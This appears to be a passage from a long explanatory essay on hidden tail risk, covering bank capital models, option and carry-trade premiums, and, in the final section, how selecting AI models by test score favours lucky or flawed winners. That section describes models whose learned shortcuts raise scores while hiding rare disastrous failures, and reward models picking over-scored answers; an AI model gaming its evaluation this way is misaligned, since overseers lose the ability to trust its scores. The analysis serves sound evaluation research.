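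The link to capital rules is weaker here than in the conduit study. For most of the period, all corporate loans had the same formal risk weight, so a bank could not save capital by choosing better-rated ones. Iannotta and colleagues reply that bank examiners had informally used ratings for decades to judge a bank's risk. Another reason weakly capitalized banks may have wanted risk is that their owners had less to lose if the bank failed.

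The effect on the whole system also seems modest. In a second test, Iannotta and colleagues found that banks with less valuable future business held assets with more market risk. They calculated that if each bank had a 3 percent chance of failing, a typical difference of this kind would raise the share of banks failing in the worst case out of a thousand from 8 to 9 percent.

### When banks measure their own risk

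Regulators knew that broad risk weights were crude. The second Basel accord, which Germany implemented in 2007, let large banks calculate capital requirements with their own risk models, subject to approval. A bank estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and riskier loans required more capital.

The change also gave banks a reason to underestimate risk. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) could test whether they did, because German supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time. A company might have loans from two banks, one already using its estimate to set capital and the other still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the same company's chance of default.

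The estimates used to calculate capital requirements were 22 to 29 percent lower than other estimates for the same company in the same year. For a typical loan, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Capital for all the loans under the new system would have been €34.7 billion, or 76 percent, higher if the banks had used actual default rates.

Banks underestimated default risk most when they had little capital to spare, and on loans where a small change in the estimate saved the most capital. Honest mistakes could explain low estimates, but not why they occurred mainly where they benefited the banks. The interest rates on the loans also predicted defaults better than the official estimates did. Behn and colleagues note that this suggests the banks knew which loans were risky and charged for it.

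The problem was worst in loans that banks made after the reform. Banks don't seem to have rewritten their old estimates, since the estimate for an existing loan stayed about the same when the loan moved to the new system. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. A model that predicts well for loans that bankers chose without regard to it may predict badly once they look for loans that score well on it.

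The low requirements also helped banks grow. Banks that adopted the new system, generally the largest, increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that kept the old one. This is direct evidence that an official measure can shift business toward institutions with unmeasured risk. However, it comes from the years after 2007, and the study did not test whether the extra lending was harmful overall.

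### Other explanations for the boom

Rating agencies may simply have made mistakes. Large-scale subprime lending was new, so they had little data on how such loans performed in bad times. In March 2007 the agency Fitch told an investment firm that its own model assumed house prices would rise steadily, as they had for the previous 50 years. Fitch said the model would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent for an extended period. This was a peso problem. Coval and colleagues show that even much smaller errors could ruin a second-round CDO.

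Honest mistakes are hard to separate from the effects of incentives here because issuers, rather than investors, pay for ratings. By 2006 Moody's earned 44 percent of its revenue from rating structured products, more than from rating corporate bonds. An issuer that can choose among agencies tends to prefer the one with the most optimistic model, even if that agency is sincere. Some analysts had doubts, and the SEC found a 2007 message in which one complained that her agency's model did not capture "half" of a deal's risk.

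Strong demand for safe assets is another explanation. Interest rates were low, and many investors could hold only highly rated securities. Fewer than 1 percent of corporate issues had an AAA rating, compared with about 60 percent of structured products. This demand would have encouraged banks to create AAA securities under any capital rule. But it does not explain why banks kept so much of the risk themselves through conduits, or why they chose the type of guarantee that required less capital.

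Many large banks avoided conduits, and the median conduit exposure in Acharya and colleagues' sample from 2000 to 2006 was zero. Wells Fargo sponsored none, while Citigroup's were larger than its Tier 1 capital. Competition therefore did not force every bank to take this risk or drive out those that refused. The boom may have been too short for that, or the profits too small. A profit of 6 cents per $100 of conduit assets would not have given a sponsor a decisive lead over a bank without conduits.

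### Leverage ratios, output floors and private ratings

After the crisis, regulators added a leverage ratio in the third Basel accord. It ignores risk weights and requires banks to hold Tier 1 capital of at least 3 percent of their total exposures. If this rule applied to the security in the earlier example on its own, the bank would need $3 of capital instead of $1.60, and its return on equity would fall from 22.8 to 14 percent. Switching to the higher-yielding security would add 10 percentage points to that return instead of almost 19, so the bank would still have some incentive to switch.

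A leverage ratio treats government bonds and risky loans alike, so a bank close to the limit has a reason to replace its bonds with risky loans. The ratio also depends on which assets are counted. American banks already had to pass a leverage test before 2008, but they could keep conduits out of it by selling the "expected loss" to a third party. Because historical default rates were so low, the notes they sold covered only about 0.1 percent of conduit assets, and the bank still bore the rare large loss.

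The output floor addresses the problem that Behn and colleagues found. When a bank uses its own models, its total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. If a bank's only assets are $100 of loans, with a standard weight of 100 percent and a modeled weight of 40 percent, the floor raises its required capital from $3.20 to $5.80. The European Union introduced the floor at 50 percent in 2025, raised it to 55 percent for 2026 and plans to reach 72.5 percent in 2030. Britain plans to introduce it in January 2027. The United States has loosened its leverage rules for its largest banks from April 2026, partly so that they would hold and trade more government bonds.

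Neither remedy makes capital requirements depend on whether an asset fails in a recession. Iannotta and colleagues note that the Basel formulas for banks' own models assume that corporate loans with the same default probability are nearly equally tied to the economy. A bank can still choose the loans most closely tied to the economy and earn the higher yield.

American insurers have the same incentive, because their capital requirements also depend on ratings. Iannotta and colleagues cite Bo Becker and Victoria Ivashina, who found that insurers bought 82 percent of the highest-yielding new bonds in the top regulatory class, compared with 75 percent of the lowest-yielding. This preference for higher yields was strongest among insurers with less capital.

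Insurers now also hold many securities with private ratings, which only the issuer and the investors can see. Staff at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the joint body of American state insurance regulators, compared some of these ratings with their own assessments and found them nearly three notches higher on average. The staff may have been too strict, and only losses in a downturn will show whose estimates were closer. Until then, an insurer whose securities are rated generously needs less capital than a competitor whose securities are rated strictly, and can use the savings to offer customers better terms.

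## Whether sellers of disaster insurance are overpaid or fairly paid

Banks, insurers and fund managers who take on tail risk are usually paid for it, for example through an option premium or a higher yield. If the pay is high enough, investors who move their money to such firms and managers may be making a sensible choice. Economists have tried to measure how much those who take on tail risk earn for it on average, and to explain why.

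### Explanations for the same profit

Suppose a seller charges $10 a year for a contract that pays $100 if there is a crash. Over twenty years with one crash, the seller collects $200, pays out $100 and keeps an average of $5 a year.

The profits from selling disaster insurance could be fair pay for losing money at a bad time. People lose jobs and savings in a crash, so an extra dollar is worth more to them then. If crashes come in 5 percent of years and a dollar in a crash year is worth about 2.1 times as much as in an ordinary year, a price of $10 favors neither side.

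Strong demand could also explain the profit. Even if the typical investor values a dollar in a crash no more than any other dollar, dealers can charge twice the average payout when many people want protection and only a few dealers sell it.

Or the profit could be an illusion caused by the peso problem. If crashes actually come in 10 percent of years, $10 only just covers the average payout, but there would still be a 39 percent chance of at most one crash in twenty years.

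Sellers can also charge too little. A seller charging $3 a year would collect $60 over the same twenty years and pay out $100, but would still show a profit in nineteen of those years.

If the pay is fair, tail sellers can grow without anyone making a mistake. The tail seller in the running example would have to earn 12.2 percent in good years, instead of 8, to be paid fairly at the same ratio of 2.1. Its long-run growth would then be 4.9 percent a year, more than the cautious investor's 3.9. If strong demand has raised the price, new sellers are useful because they bring it down. But if the profit is an illusion or the price is too low, investors are putting money into a strategy that is worse than it looks. At the original 8 percent, the tail seller is underpaid if a dollar in a crash year is worth even 3 percent more than in an ordinary year.

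The economists Thomas Rietz and Robert Barro argued that stocks have returned so much more than safe assets because investors fear a rare disaster, such as a depression or a war, and the extra return is fair pay for bearing that risk. Barro estimated from twentieth-century history that a country has about a 1.7 percent chance of such a disaster each year. In a country that has escaped disaster, stockholders will have earned more than they could reasonably have expected, so their pay can look too high in the data even if it was fair.

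### Ilmanen and Taleb

In *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?*, Ilmanen (2012) surveyed research on many markets and concluded that selling insurance against financial catastrophes has been profitable in the long run, as has selling investments that resemble lottery tickets. Ilmanen sees the insurance profits as a natural reward for risk, but thinks investors' irrationality better explains the lottery profits. Theory alone could not have settled whether selling insurance pays, because some investors may prefer one big loss to a series of small ones and would therefore sell insurance too cheaply.

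In a published comment on the article, Taleb (2013) objected that no study had convincingly shown that financial markets overprice small probabilities. He was then affiliated with Universa Investments, a firm that buys crash protection for its clients.

One objection is that the samples are far too short. Ilmanen left out the 1987 crash, and even a sample that includes it is weak evidence about options that pay only after extreme moves. Taleb calculated that an option requiring a move of 20 standard deviations would return 230,000 times its daily cost if the move happened, enough to cover buying it every trading day for about 900 years. For a move of 12 standard deviations, the return would be 5,000 times the daily cost, enough for about 20 years.

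Sellers can also be ruined by options that never pay out. An option's implied volatility is the amount of future price movement that would justify its price. If it quadruples, an option with a strike price at the current market price becomes four times as expensive, but one with a strike price 10 standard deviations away becomes 143 times as expensive. This may bankrupt a seller who has to post collateral. The speculator Victor Niederhoffer went bust this way, and the options expired worthless a few weeks later.

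Taleb also argued that simple averages can make a buyer's gain look like a loss. Suppose someone buys protection at a volatility of 10 percent in two periods, and actual volatility is 4 percent in the first and 15 percent in the second. The average is 9.5 percent, so the buyer seems to have lost money. But contracts on variance pay according to the square of volatility, so the buyer has made a profit, because 4² + 15² is 241 and 10² + 10² is 200.

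Finally, Taleb pointed to bank loans, another form of tail selling. The International Monetary Fund estimated the losses of 2008 at more than $5 trillion, which Taleb said would cancel every gain from tail selling in economic history. Losses that large are a strong reason to include loans, but Taleb gave no total for the gains, which would include the interest banks earned in earlier decades.

Ilmanen replied that the article had not recommended selling insurance. It had found that sellers earn positive long-run returns but suffer sharp losses in bad times. He was surprised that Taleb had not stressed the losses, since the main benefit of owning options is that they pay off in bad times. Ilmanen had also acknowledged in his book, excerpted by O'Reilly as *Volatility selling (on equity indices)*, that volatility sellers' good results between the 1987 and 2008 crashes partly reflect a peso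 problem.

The two disagree less than their tone suggests. Taleb accepted that options close to the current market price are expensive and recalled selling them. They mainly disagree about options that pay off only after extreme market moves, and a few decades of data are not enough to determine who is right about those.

### What index put options have paid

The best data cover put options on the S&P 500, which pay their owner if the index falls below a set level, the strike price. In *Understanding Index Option Returns*, Broadie, Chernov and Johannes (2009) calculated what buyers would have earned by holding one-month puts to expiry from August 1987 to June 2005. Although this period includes the 1987 crash, buyers of puts with a strike 6 percent below the index lost an average of 57 percent of their money per month.

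Such a loss does not prove that the puts were too expensive. Stocks usually rise, and a put is a leveraged bet that they will fall, so its buyer should expect to lose money. In the Black–Scholes model, the standard formula for pricing options, the expected loss on this put is 21 percent a month even though its price is fair. Average returns are also very uncertain, because a few enormous gains offset many total losses. Broadie and colleagues simulated 25,000 histories as long as the real one to see how often fairly priced puts would have average returns as bad as the real ones did.

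| Strike below the index | Actual monthly return | Expected in Black–Scholes | Chance of a result this bad | Chance if volatility varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | −56.8% | −20.6% | 8.1% | 24.1% |
| 4% | −52.3% | −17.6% | 1.7% | 9.3% |
| 2% | −44.7% | −14.6% | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| 0% | −29.9% | −12.0% | 2.2% | 7.3% |

The puts with the worst returns provide the weakest evidence of overpricing. At a fair price, the average return on the 6 percent put over 215 months could easily fall between −65 and +28 percent. Buyers of this put lost 86 percent a month on average from January 1995 to September 2000, but gained 67 percent a month from October 2000 to February 2003.

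Broadie and colleagues found stronger evidence in straddles, which combine a put and a call at the same strike. A straddle pays if the index moves far in either direction, so its return depends much less on whether stocks rose. Straddle buyers lost significantly more than Black–Scholes predicts, because implied volatility averaged 17 percent while the index's actual volatility was 15 percent.

The variance premium is the gap between the variance implied by option prices and the variance that follows. If implied volatility had been constant at 17 percent and actual volatility at 15 percent, sellers would have collected 289 for every 225 they paid out, or 28 percent more. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) lists research reporting similar premiums in the markets for government bonds, commodities, currencies and credit.

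The premium could still be fair pay for the risk sellers take. Broadie and colleagues estimated that the index would suddenly fall by 15 percent or more about once in twenty years. Put prices would be close to the real ones if investors were averse to such jumps or uncertain about how volatile the market would be. The later study *Pricing of Volatility and Jump Risks in the Cross-Section* found that the ordinary reward for holding stocks cannot explain put buyers' losses unless a reward for bearing changes in volatility is added. Neither result shows whether the reward reflects most investors' preferences or a shortage of sellers.

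### Fear of crashes or too few sellers

*The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium* (Dew-Becker and Giglio, 2025) offers a way to separate these explanations. Traders can imitate a put by betting against the index, increasing the bet when the index falls and reducing it when the index rises. Lo's second fictional fund did the reverse to imitate a put seller. Dew-Becker and Giglio calculated what the imitation put would have earned from 1926 to 2022, a period six decades longer than the record for real one-month puts.

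The imitation works as protection. Its returns were more than 90 percent correlated with those of real puts, and it would have paid well in the worst crashes of the century. If ordinary stock investors dreaded crashes, they would demand higher returns after the market fell, and stocks would tend to rebound. Anyone imitating puts would have just increased their bet against stocks, so they would lose money on the rebound, and the imitation would be expensive too.

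Dew-Becker and Giglio compared real puts with the imitation ones after subtracting the part of each return that came from ordinary exposure to the stock market. The imitation puts earned about zero over the century, while buyers of real puts did much worse until about 2010. This suggests that option buyers were paying for something other than the average stockholder's fear of crashes.

Dew-Becker and Giglio favor the explanation that options used to be expensive because sellers were scarce. Many investors could buy options, but few could easily sell them, so dealers had to bear the risk and charged for it. The dealers' exposure to sharp market moves was large until around the 2008 financial crisis, then shrank to roughly zero. Hedging also became cheaper. The risk of sudden jumps showed no clear decline, so it can't explain why options became cheaper.

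The evidence for a shortage is good but has gaps. Few investors could have traded cheaply enough for the imitation to work. The imitation might also fail in a disaster unlike any in the sample, such as the market falling by half before anyone could trade. Dew-Becker and Giglio acknowledge that investors may have feared such an event, in which case some of the premium was fair pay.

### The premium since 2010

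The extra cost of real puts seems to have disappeared. Dew-Becker and Giglio measured it with the information ratio, the Sharpe ratio of the return left after subtracting ordinary market exposure. For buyers of puts 5 percent below the index, the ratio was −0.6 before May 2012 and 0.09 from then through 2022. Most of the change came before the March 2020 crash, so one lucky payout does not fully explain it.

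Sellers of variance earn a premium because variance rises when stocks fall, and investors pay for protection against that. But the premium is no larger than we would expect from how variance moves with the stock market. Investors can earn a similar premium by holding stocks.

*The Reconfiguration Premium* (2026) provides some evidence that the premium was also a poor guide to risk. It ranks 27 years of monthly results from selling variance by an index of changes in how assets move together. The quarter of months with the most change produced 64 percent of the total gains. Sellers lost money in 15 percent of these months, compared with 29 percent of the months with the least change, and their worst loss was about a third of the worst loss in those calmer months. If the premium compensated sellers for expected losses, the months that paid the most should have been riskier. But a quarter of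 the sample is only about eighty months, so it could be missing a rare crash.

Selling puts can earn a good return for the risk without earning a high return. Dubach's *Long Volatility Premium* cites Oleg Bondarenko's calculation that an index of put selling earned 9.54 percent a year, slightly less than the S&P 500's 9.80 percent. But the index's volatility was 10 percent, and the S&P 500's was 15 percent. A manager who borrowed enough to raise the volatility of put selling to 15 percent would have beaten stocks by about 3 percentage points a year before costs. Put sellers therefore need leverage to earn more than stockholders, and leverage makes a crash more likely to ruin them.

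### Hedge funds compared with simple put selling

Many hedge fund investors have paid high fees for returns they could have earned by selling puts. Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford found in 2015 that hedge fund returns closely resemble those of a mechanical strategy of selling puts on the S&P 500, as Dew-Becker and Giglio note. Under standard models, the funds had appeared to earn 6 to 10 percentage points of extra return a year before fees between 1996 and 2012. Jurek and Stafford argue that much of this was the pay a small group of specialists would require for bearing crash losses.

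On this view, the funds' returns could be fair compensation for disaster risk without being a sign of skill. An investor who knew this might still hold the funds, but would have little reason to pay their managers 20 percent of the profits.

Hedge funds may also have helped bring down the premium. Dew-Becker and Giglio suggest that as the industry grew, it supplied more of the protection option buyers wanted.

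### Currency carry trades

In a carry trade, an investor borrows in a currency with low interest rates, lends in one with high rates, and earns the difference unless the high-rate currency falls. *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues, 2011) studied an equal mix of such trades in 20 currencies from 1976 to 2009.

| February 1976 to July 2009 | Carry trades | US stocks |
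|---|---|---|
| Average yearly return above the safe rate | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Volatility | 5.3% | 15.6% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Worst month | −8.9% | −23.0% |

These figures leave out trading costs, which reduced the returns but did not eliminate them. In the financial crisis, the carry trades lost 10.7 percent from peak to trough, while US stocks lost 51.6 percent. The carry trades' returns had no significant link to the stock market, consumer spending or other standard measures of bad times, so the usual form of the fair-pay explanation does not account for them.

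The profits might still have compensated investors for the risk of enormous losses in a currency crash that never came. To test this, Burnside and colleagues added options that limit the loss on each trade. If the explanation were right, the cost of the options should have used up most of the profits. The hedged trades earned only a little less than the unhedged ones.

An example shows what this implies. Suppose the unhedged trade earns 40 cents a month per $100 in normal times, the hedged trade earns 32 cents, and the hedged trade can lose at most $2. If both are fairly priced, their losses in the feared event must be in the same proportion as their normal gains. The unhedged trade would therefore lose

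$2 × 40/32 = $2.50,

which is hardly a disaster. If the event had a 0.5 percent chance of happening each month, the average loss would be only 1.25 cents, far less than the 40 cents gained. The price can be fair only if a dollar during the event is worth about 32 times as much as usual.

Burnside and colleagues conclude that this is roughly what happened. In the rare event that investors fear, money is extremely valuable, so even a moderate loss hurts. They admit that their method can always find some value of money in that event that fits the data, so they estimated it again from stocks hedged with put options and got a similar answer. Dew-Becker and Giglio's results seem to weaken this check. If a shortage of sellers made stock puts expensive in those years, put prices would overstate how much investors valued a dollar in a crash.

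Jurek reached a different conclusion about the peso problem in *Crash-Neutral Currency Carry Trades* (2014). He compared carry trades with and without option hedges in the G10 currencies, the most heavily traded currencies of developed countries, and calculated that pay for crash risk accounts for at most a third of carry returns. But Burnside's team had also found that large currency losses explain little of the profit. Both tests assume that the options were fairly priced. If options on currency crashes were too cheap, hedged trades would keep more profit than they would at fair prices.

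### When sellers charge too little

Bank shareholders bear much of the risk of a banking crisis, and sometimes their expected return is lower than that of safe assets. Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong studied 20 developed countries from 1920 to 2012 in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk* (2017). They found that bank shares were more likely to crash after bank lending had grown rapidly. Investors who understood this should have demanded higher average returns, but returns over the next one to three years were lower. After the fastest 5 percent of credit expansions, the predicted three-year return on bank shares was about 37 percentage points below that of safe assets.

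This is hard to explain as fair pay, because a shareholder could have earned more by avoiding the risk. It fits the view that optimism spreads during a boom, as in the economy with two kinds of claim, where protection was cheapest after a run of calm years. The main weakness of such evidence is that credit booms often end in several countries at once, so a sample of 20 countries contains far fewer independent crises than it seems to. Buyers of the senior mortgage tranches before 2008 appear to have made the same mistake.

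Managers may also accept too small a premium for the risks their clients bear because they want to keep their jobs. Malliaris and Yan (2015), in *Reputation Concerns and Slow-Moving Capital*, model managers whom clients replace if their reputation falls below that of a newcomer. A manager of average reputation will be dismissed after any loss, large or small, and so prefers a strategy that rarely loses. Highly regarded managers can survive a small loss and try to avoid large ones, while those with very poor reputations need a big win.

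Managers can prefer a strategy that succeeds more often even when it earns less on average. Suppose a skilled manager of average reputation can choose between a strategy that succeeds 95 percent of the time and one that succeeds 90 percent of the time and earns 8 percent on average. In the model, the manager will choose the first even if it earns up to 5.4 percentage points less, because a dismissed manager loses a whole period's fee, while a lower return reduces the fee only slightly.

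Malliaris and Yan found that four of ten hedge fund style indexes had significantly more extreme losses than gains. Funds in these four categories held over 40 percent of the assets, while the only category with the opposite pattern held less than 1 percent. This fits the model, but it would also fit if tail sellers were generously paid, so we can't infer from a strategy's popularity whether its investors are paid fairly.

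### How pay changes as sellers arrive

Put sellers were probably overpaid from the late 1980s until about 2010, mainly because there were too few of them, and have earned roughly fair pay since. Carry traders earned high returns for three decades, but researchers still disagree about why. Bank shareholders were underpaid after credit booms, when the risk was greatest. Nobody has enough data to say whether sellers of options on the most extreme moves are overpaid.

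A good record can mislead investors even when the past profits were real. In 2010, more than twenty years of data, including two major crashes, showed that put sellers had been well paid. But by then other investors had seen the same opportunity, and the extra pay was disappearing. If sellers keep arriving after the price of puts has become fair, they will push it too low, and in calm years their profits will still look like the reward for a good strategy.

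## Picking the best-scoring AI model and the optimizer's curse

AI developers choose among models much as investors choose among funds. Developers train several versions with different data or settings, score each one on a set of test tasks, and keep the one with the highest score. That score can mislead them because luck probably raised it, and because it leaves out any failure that the test did not trigger. Hidden tail risk comes from these untriggered failures, and many methods of correcting for luck don't address them.

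### Why the best score is usually too high

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers analysts who estimate the value of several plans, such as different ways to develop an oil field, and recommend the one with the highest estimate. It shows that the recommended plan tends to disappoint, even if the estimates are right on average.

Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Call the plan with the highest estimate the winner. Then

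winner's estimate − winner's true value
≥ winner's estimate − true value of the best plan
≥ estimate of the best plan − true value of the best plan.

The first inequality holds because no plan is worth more than the best one, and the second because no estimate is higher than the winner's. The last line is zero on average because the estimates are right on average. So the winner's estimate is too high on average, unless the best plan always wins.

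If three plans are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise on average. With ten plans, it is too high by 1.54. The overestimate shrinks when the plans' true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. According to their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), if three plans are one standard deviation apart, the plan with the highest estimate is the best one 73 percent of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.54, not the 0.22 given in the original article. Errors that affect all plans equally, such as a wrong oil price, don't add to the average overestimate.

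Suppose that the true quality of AI models has a standard deviation of 1, and that test noise does too. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best score among ten models is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.2 points. Only half of the variance in scores comes from true quality, so the winner is on average only 1.1 points better than an average model.

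| Models tested | Winner's score above average | Winner's true quality above average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Testing more models makes the winner's score more misleading, but it also finds better models. If all the scores are equally noisy, the developer should still pick the top-scoring model but expect it to perform less well than its score indicates.

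### How a hidden flaw can win

Selection favors models with a hidden flaw only if the flaw goes with a higher score. Suppose a developer tests 100 models, and 20 of them have learned a shortcut that fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks. Apart from the shortcut's effect, all the models' scores follow the same normal distribution. A test of 1,000 tasks misses the flaw in about 90 percent (0.9999^1,000) of the models that have it. The chance that the top-scoring model is flawed depends on how the shortcut affects the score.

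| Effect of the shortcut on the score | Chance that a flawed model wins |
|---|---|
| Raises it by one standard deviation | 74% |
| None | 20% |
| Lowers it by one standard deviation | 1.4% |

In the top row, the shortcut raises the model's score, much as the premium raises a tail seller's returns. If the shortcut has no effect on the score, the developer has the same 20 percent chance of getting a flawed model as someone who picks at random. If the shortcut comes with a lower score, perhaps because careless training caused both, picking the top scorer gives good protection against it.

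A more precise test can make a developer more likely to pick a flawed model. Suppose half of the variation in scores is noise, and the developer removes it by using many more ordinary tasks that still don't trigger the failure. The shortcut's advantage is then larger relative to the remaining differences between models, so the developer picks a flawed model about 90 percent of the time instead of 74.

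The developer also can't determine from the score whether the shortcut is worth having. If it adds one cent of value per task, it is worth having when each failure costs $50, because failures then cost half a cent per task on average. It is not worth having when each failure costs $500, which raises that average to 5 cents.

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, analyzed a similar danger in engineering and chemistry, where researchers replace an expensive test with a prediction called a surrogate score. They proved that two prediction methods can have the same average error even though one picks the best candidate and the other picks one of the worst. This can happen because the choice depends on errors at the top of the ranking, which hardly affect the average.

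A random check of candidates can therefore be falsely reassuring. Suppose a surrogate badly overrates one candidate in 1,000, and an overrated candidate always ranks first. If researchers screen 200 candidates in each search, the winner will be overrated in about 18 percent of searches (1 − 0.999^200).

### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Some AI systems improve themselves by proposing changes and keeping those that raise their score on a small test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much of the apparent improvement was real. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, scored them on a fixed set of questions, and kept the best if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also measured performance on 600 questions not used in the selection. The tasks were classifying general questions,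 classifying bank customers' requests, and solving school mathematics problems.

With 16 selection questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on the separate questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. We would expect this from luck, because if a model's true accuracy is 70 percent, the standard deviation of its score is about 11 points on 16 questions and 3 points on 256.

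The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39 percent of later rewrites were improvements. The overstatement was especially misleading when the model started with good instructions. With 16 selection questions, a newer model appeared to gain 12.5 and 14.1 points on the two classification tasks, but its accuracy on the separate questions fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other.

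A misleading score did not always lead to a worse choice. GEPA, a program that revises instructions after analyzing mistakes, reported a gain of 38.8 points on general questions when it used 16 selection questions. The real gain was 19.2 points, but it was about the same when GEPA used 256 selection questions.

This study is good evidence of the optimizer's curse, at least for rewriting instructions. It doesn't show whether the loops favor hidden tail risk, because Hu and Tang measured ordinary accuracy, not rare disasters.

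### Choosing designs by a predicted score

Aircraft designers can test a wing by simulating the airflow in detail, but each simulation takes about 30 hours of processor time. An AI model called AeroTransformer predicts the result in about a second. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared search programs and AI agents that could use up to 4,096 of these predictions and 32 detailed simulations to find an efficient wing.

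One program submitted the 32 wings with the best predictions. The share of simulations that produced a valid result was 0 percent for wings designed to carry light loads, 26 percent for medium loads and 37 percent for heavy loads. When a similar program used the simulation results to guide its search, these shares rose to 4, 77 and 77 percent.

AeroTransformer had learned only from simulations that worked, so it often predicted excellent results for wings whose simulations would fail. This resembles the peso problem, because the failures were missing from the data. Unlike tail risks, however, these failures were common and quickly became visible. A failed simulation also doesn't prove that the wing is bad.

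An AI agent that could choose its own methods did much better than the program that relied on predictions alone. In 28 of 30 searches, the wing it was recommending after 32 simulations had a valid result. Frequent feedback from simulations would help less against a failure that appears once in 10,000 tests.

### Gains that exist only in the model

Companies and governments also use predictive models to decide who should receive which treatment, discount or placement. They then often use a model to estimate how much the new decisions would help. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported improvements from such decisions, and all but two relied on a model to estimate them.

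To see how wrong these estimates can be, Bastani and colleagues simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could do better than chance. The usual method still estimated employment gains of around 60 percent. Published studies of refugee placement had reported gains of 22 to 75 percent.

Many researchers try to prevent this error by fitting one model to choose the assignments and another, on separate data, to evaluate them. This removes luck that affects only one of the models, but both can still have the same systematic error. For example, analysts often design models to give cautious estimates where data are scarce, which can bias both in the same direction. The simulation shows that large gains can be spurious, but it doesn't show that the published gains were. After seeing the criticism, one of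 the refugee research teams produced new estimates that do not depend on a model of what would have happened.

### Good rankings and invisible losses

Predictions can have large errors and still rank candidates correctly. Ariq and Ahmad (2026) tested this in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, using policies, which are programs that control a simulated robot. They trained 45 policies to make one robot run and another 45 to make a different robot walk. They then ranked the policies with a world model, an AI system that has learned to predict how the robot will move.

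The world model put about 98 percent of pairs of running policies and 90 percent of pairs of walking policies in the right order (rank correlations with actual performance of 0.96 and 0.80). But when Ariq and Ahmad increased the number of candidate walking policies from 8 to 32, the gap in performance between the chosen policy and the best one available rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on their normalized scale. For running, where the ranking was almost perfect, the gap fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001.

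Ariq and Ahmad then trained ten policies for each task further inside the world model. One running policy's real score dropped from 329 to 150 while its predicted score rose from 372 to 373, so the predictions alone would not have revealed the loss. But on average the predicted scores also fell, by less than the real ones, so the damage did not generally make a policy more likely to be picked. This is closer to the example where the flaw doesn't affect the score, so the developer fails to notice it but does not select for it.

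### What fresh tests can correct

The simplest way to correct for luck is to retest the winner on tasks that were not used to choose it. In Hu and Tang's study, scoring the original and final instructions on 64 new questions removed the average overstatement of the gain. The typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, still as large as many of the gains. The extra test used only a tenth of the resources of the original search.

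A fresh test helps much less with the shortcut in the example with 100 models. The shortcut raises the score on new tasks too, so the winner keeps its lead. Even two tests of 1,000 tasks each would together miss the flaw 82 percent of the time.

The test may also need a different judge from the one used in training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to restore safe behavior in language models. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8, with nearly the same instructions, both to reward safe answers during training and to grade the final results. They had also evaluated earlier versions on the same 200 test prompts. They disclose both facts, which make it unclear how much improvement another judge would find.

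*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reduced this problem by training models with one AI judge's scores and grading them with another judge on 72 separate test tasks. This can reveal that a model has merely learned the first judge's quirks, but not a weakness that both judges share.

Ma and Zhao recommend testing the selection process itself. Researchers repeatedly draw a new group of candidates, select the one with the best surrogate score, and run the expensive test only on these winners. This measures how often winners are bad, which testing random candidates does not. For groups of 100, random checks could need roughly 100 times as many expensive tests to give the same assurance. Testing winners accounts for both lucky scores and flaws that raise the score, provided the expensive test can detect the flaws.

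### Shrinkage and pessimistic selection

A developer can also correct for luck without running new tests. Shrinkage moves each score toward the average according to how noisy it is:

estimated quality = average + [quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance)] × (score − average).

In the example with ten models, the two variances are equal, so the formula cuts the winner's lead from 2.2 to 1.1. Smith and Winkler proposed a more general version that combines each estimate with what the analyst believed beforehand. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, calls this approach hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Ben-Haim points out that the main difficulty with this approach is knowing what to assume beforehand.

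Shrinkage changes the ranking only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one model scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25, and another scores 3.5 with a noise variance of 4. If quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the first model's estimated quality is 1.6 and the second's is 0.7, so the developer should pick the model with the lower score. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, cites a 2012 paper in which Denrell and Liu made the same point about top performers.

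Shrinkage does not correct for a flaw that the test never triggered. If a shortcut raises a model's score, shrinkage reduces the model's lead but usually leaves that model in first place.

Pessimistic selection subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score before picking the highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies this method to answers from a single language model. The model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model, an AI system that scores answers, picked one. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose to 79.3 percent as the number of answers increased, then fell to 71.5 percent at 512 answers because the reward model picked strange answers that it had scored too highly.

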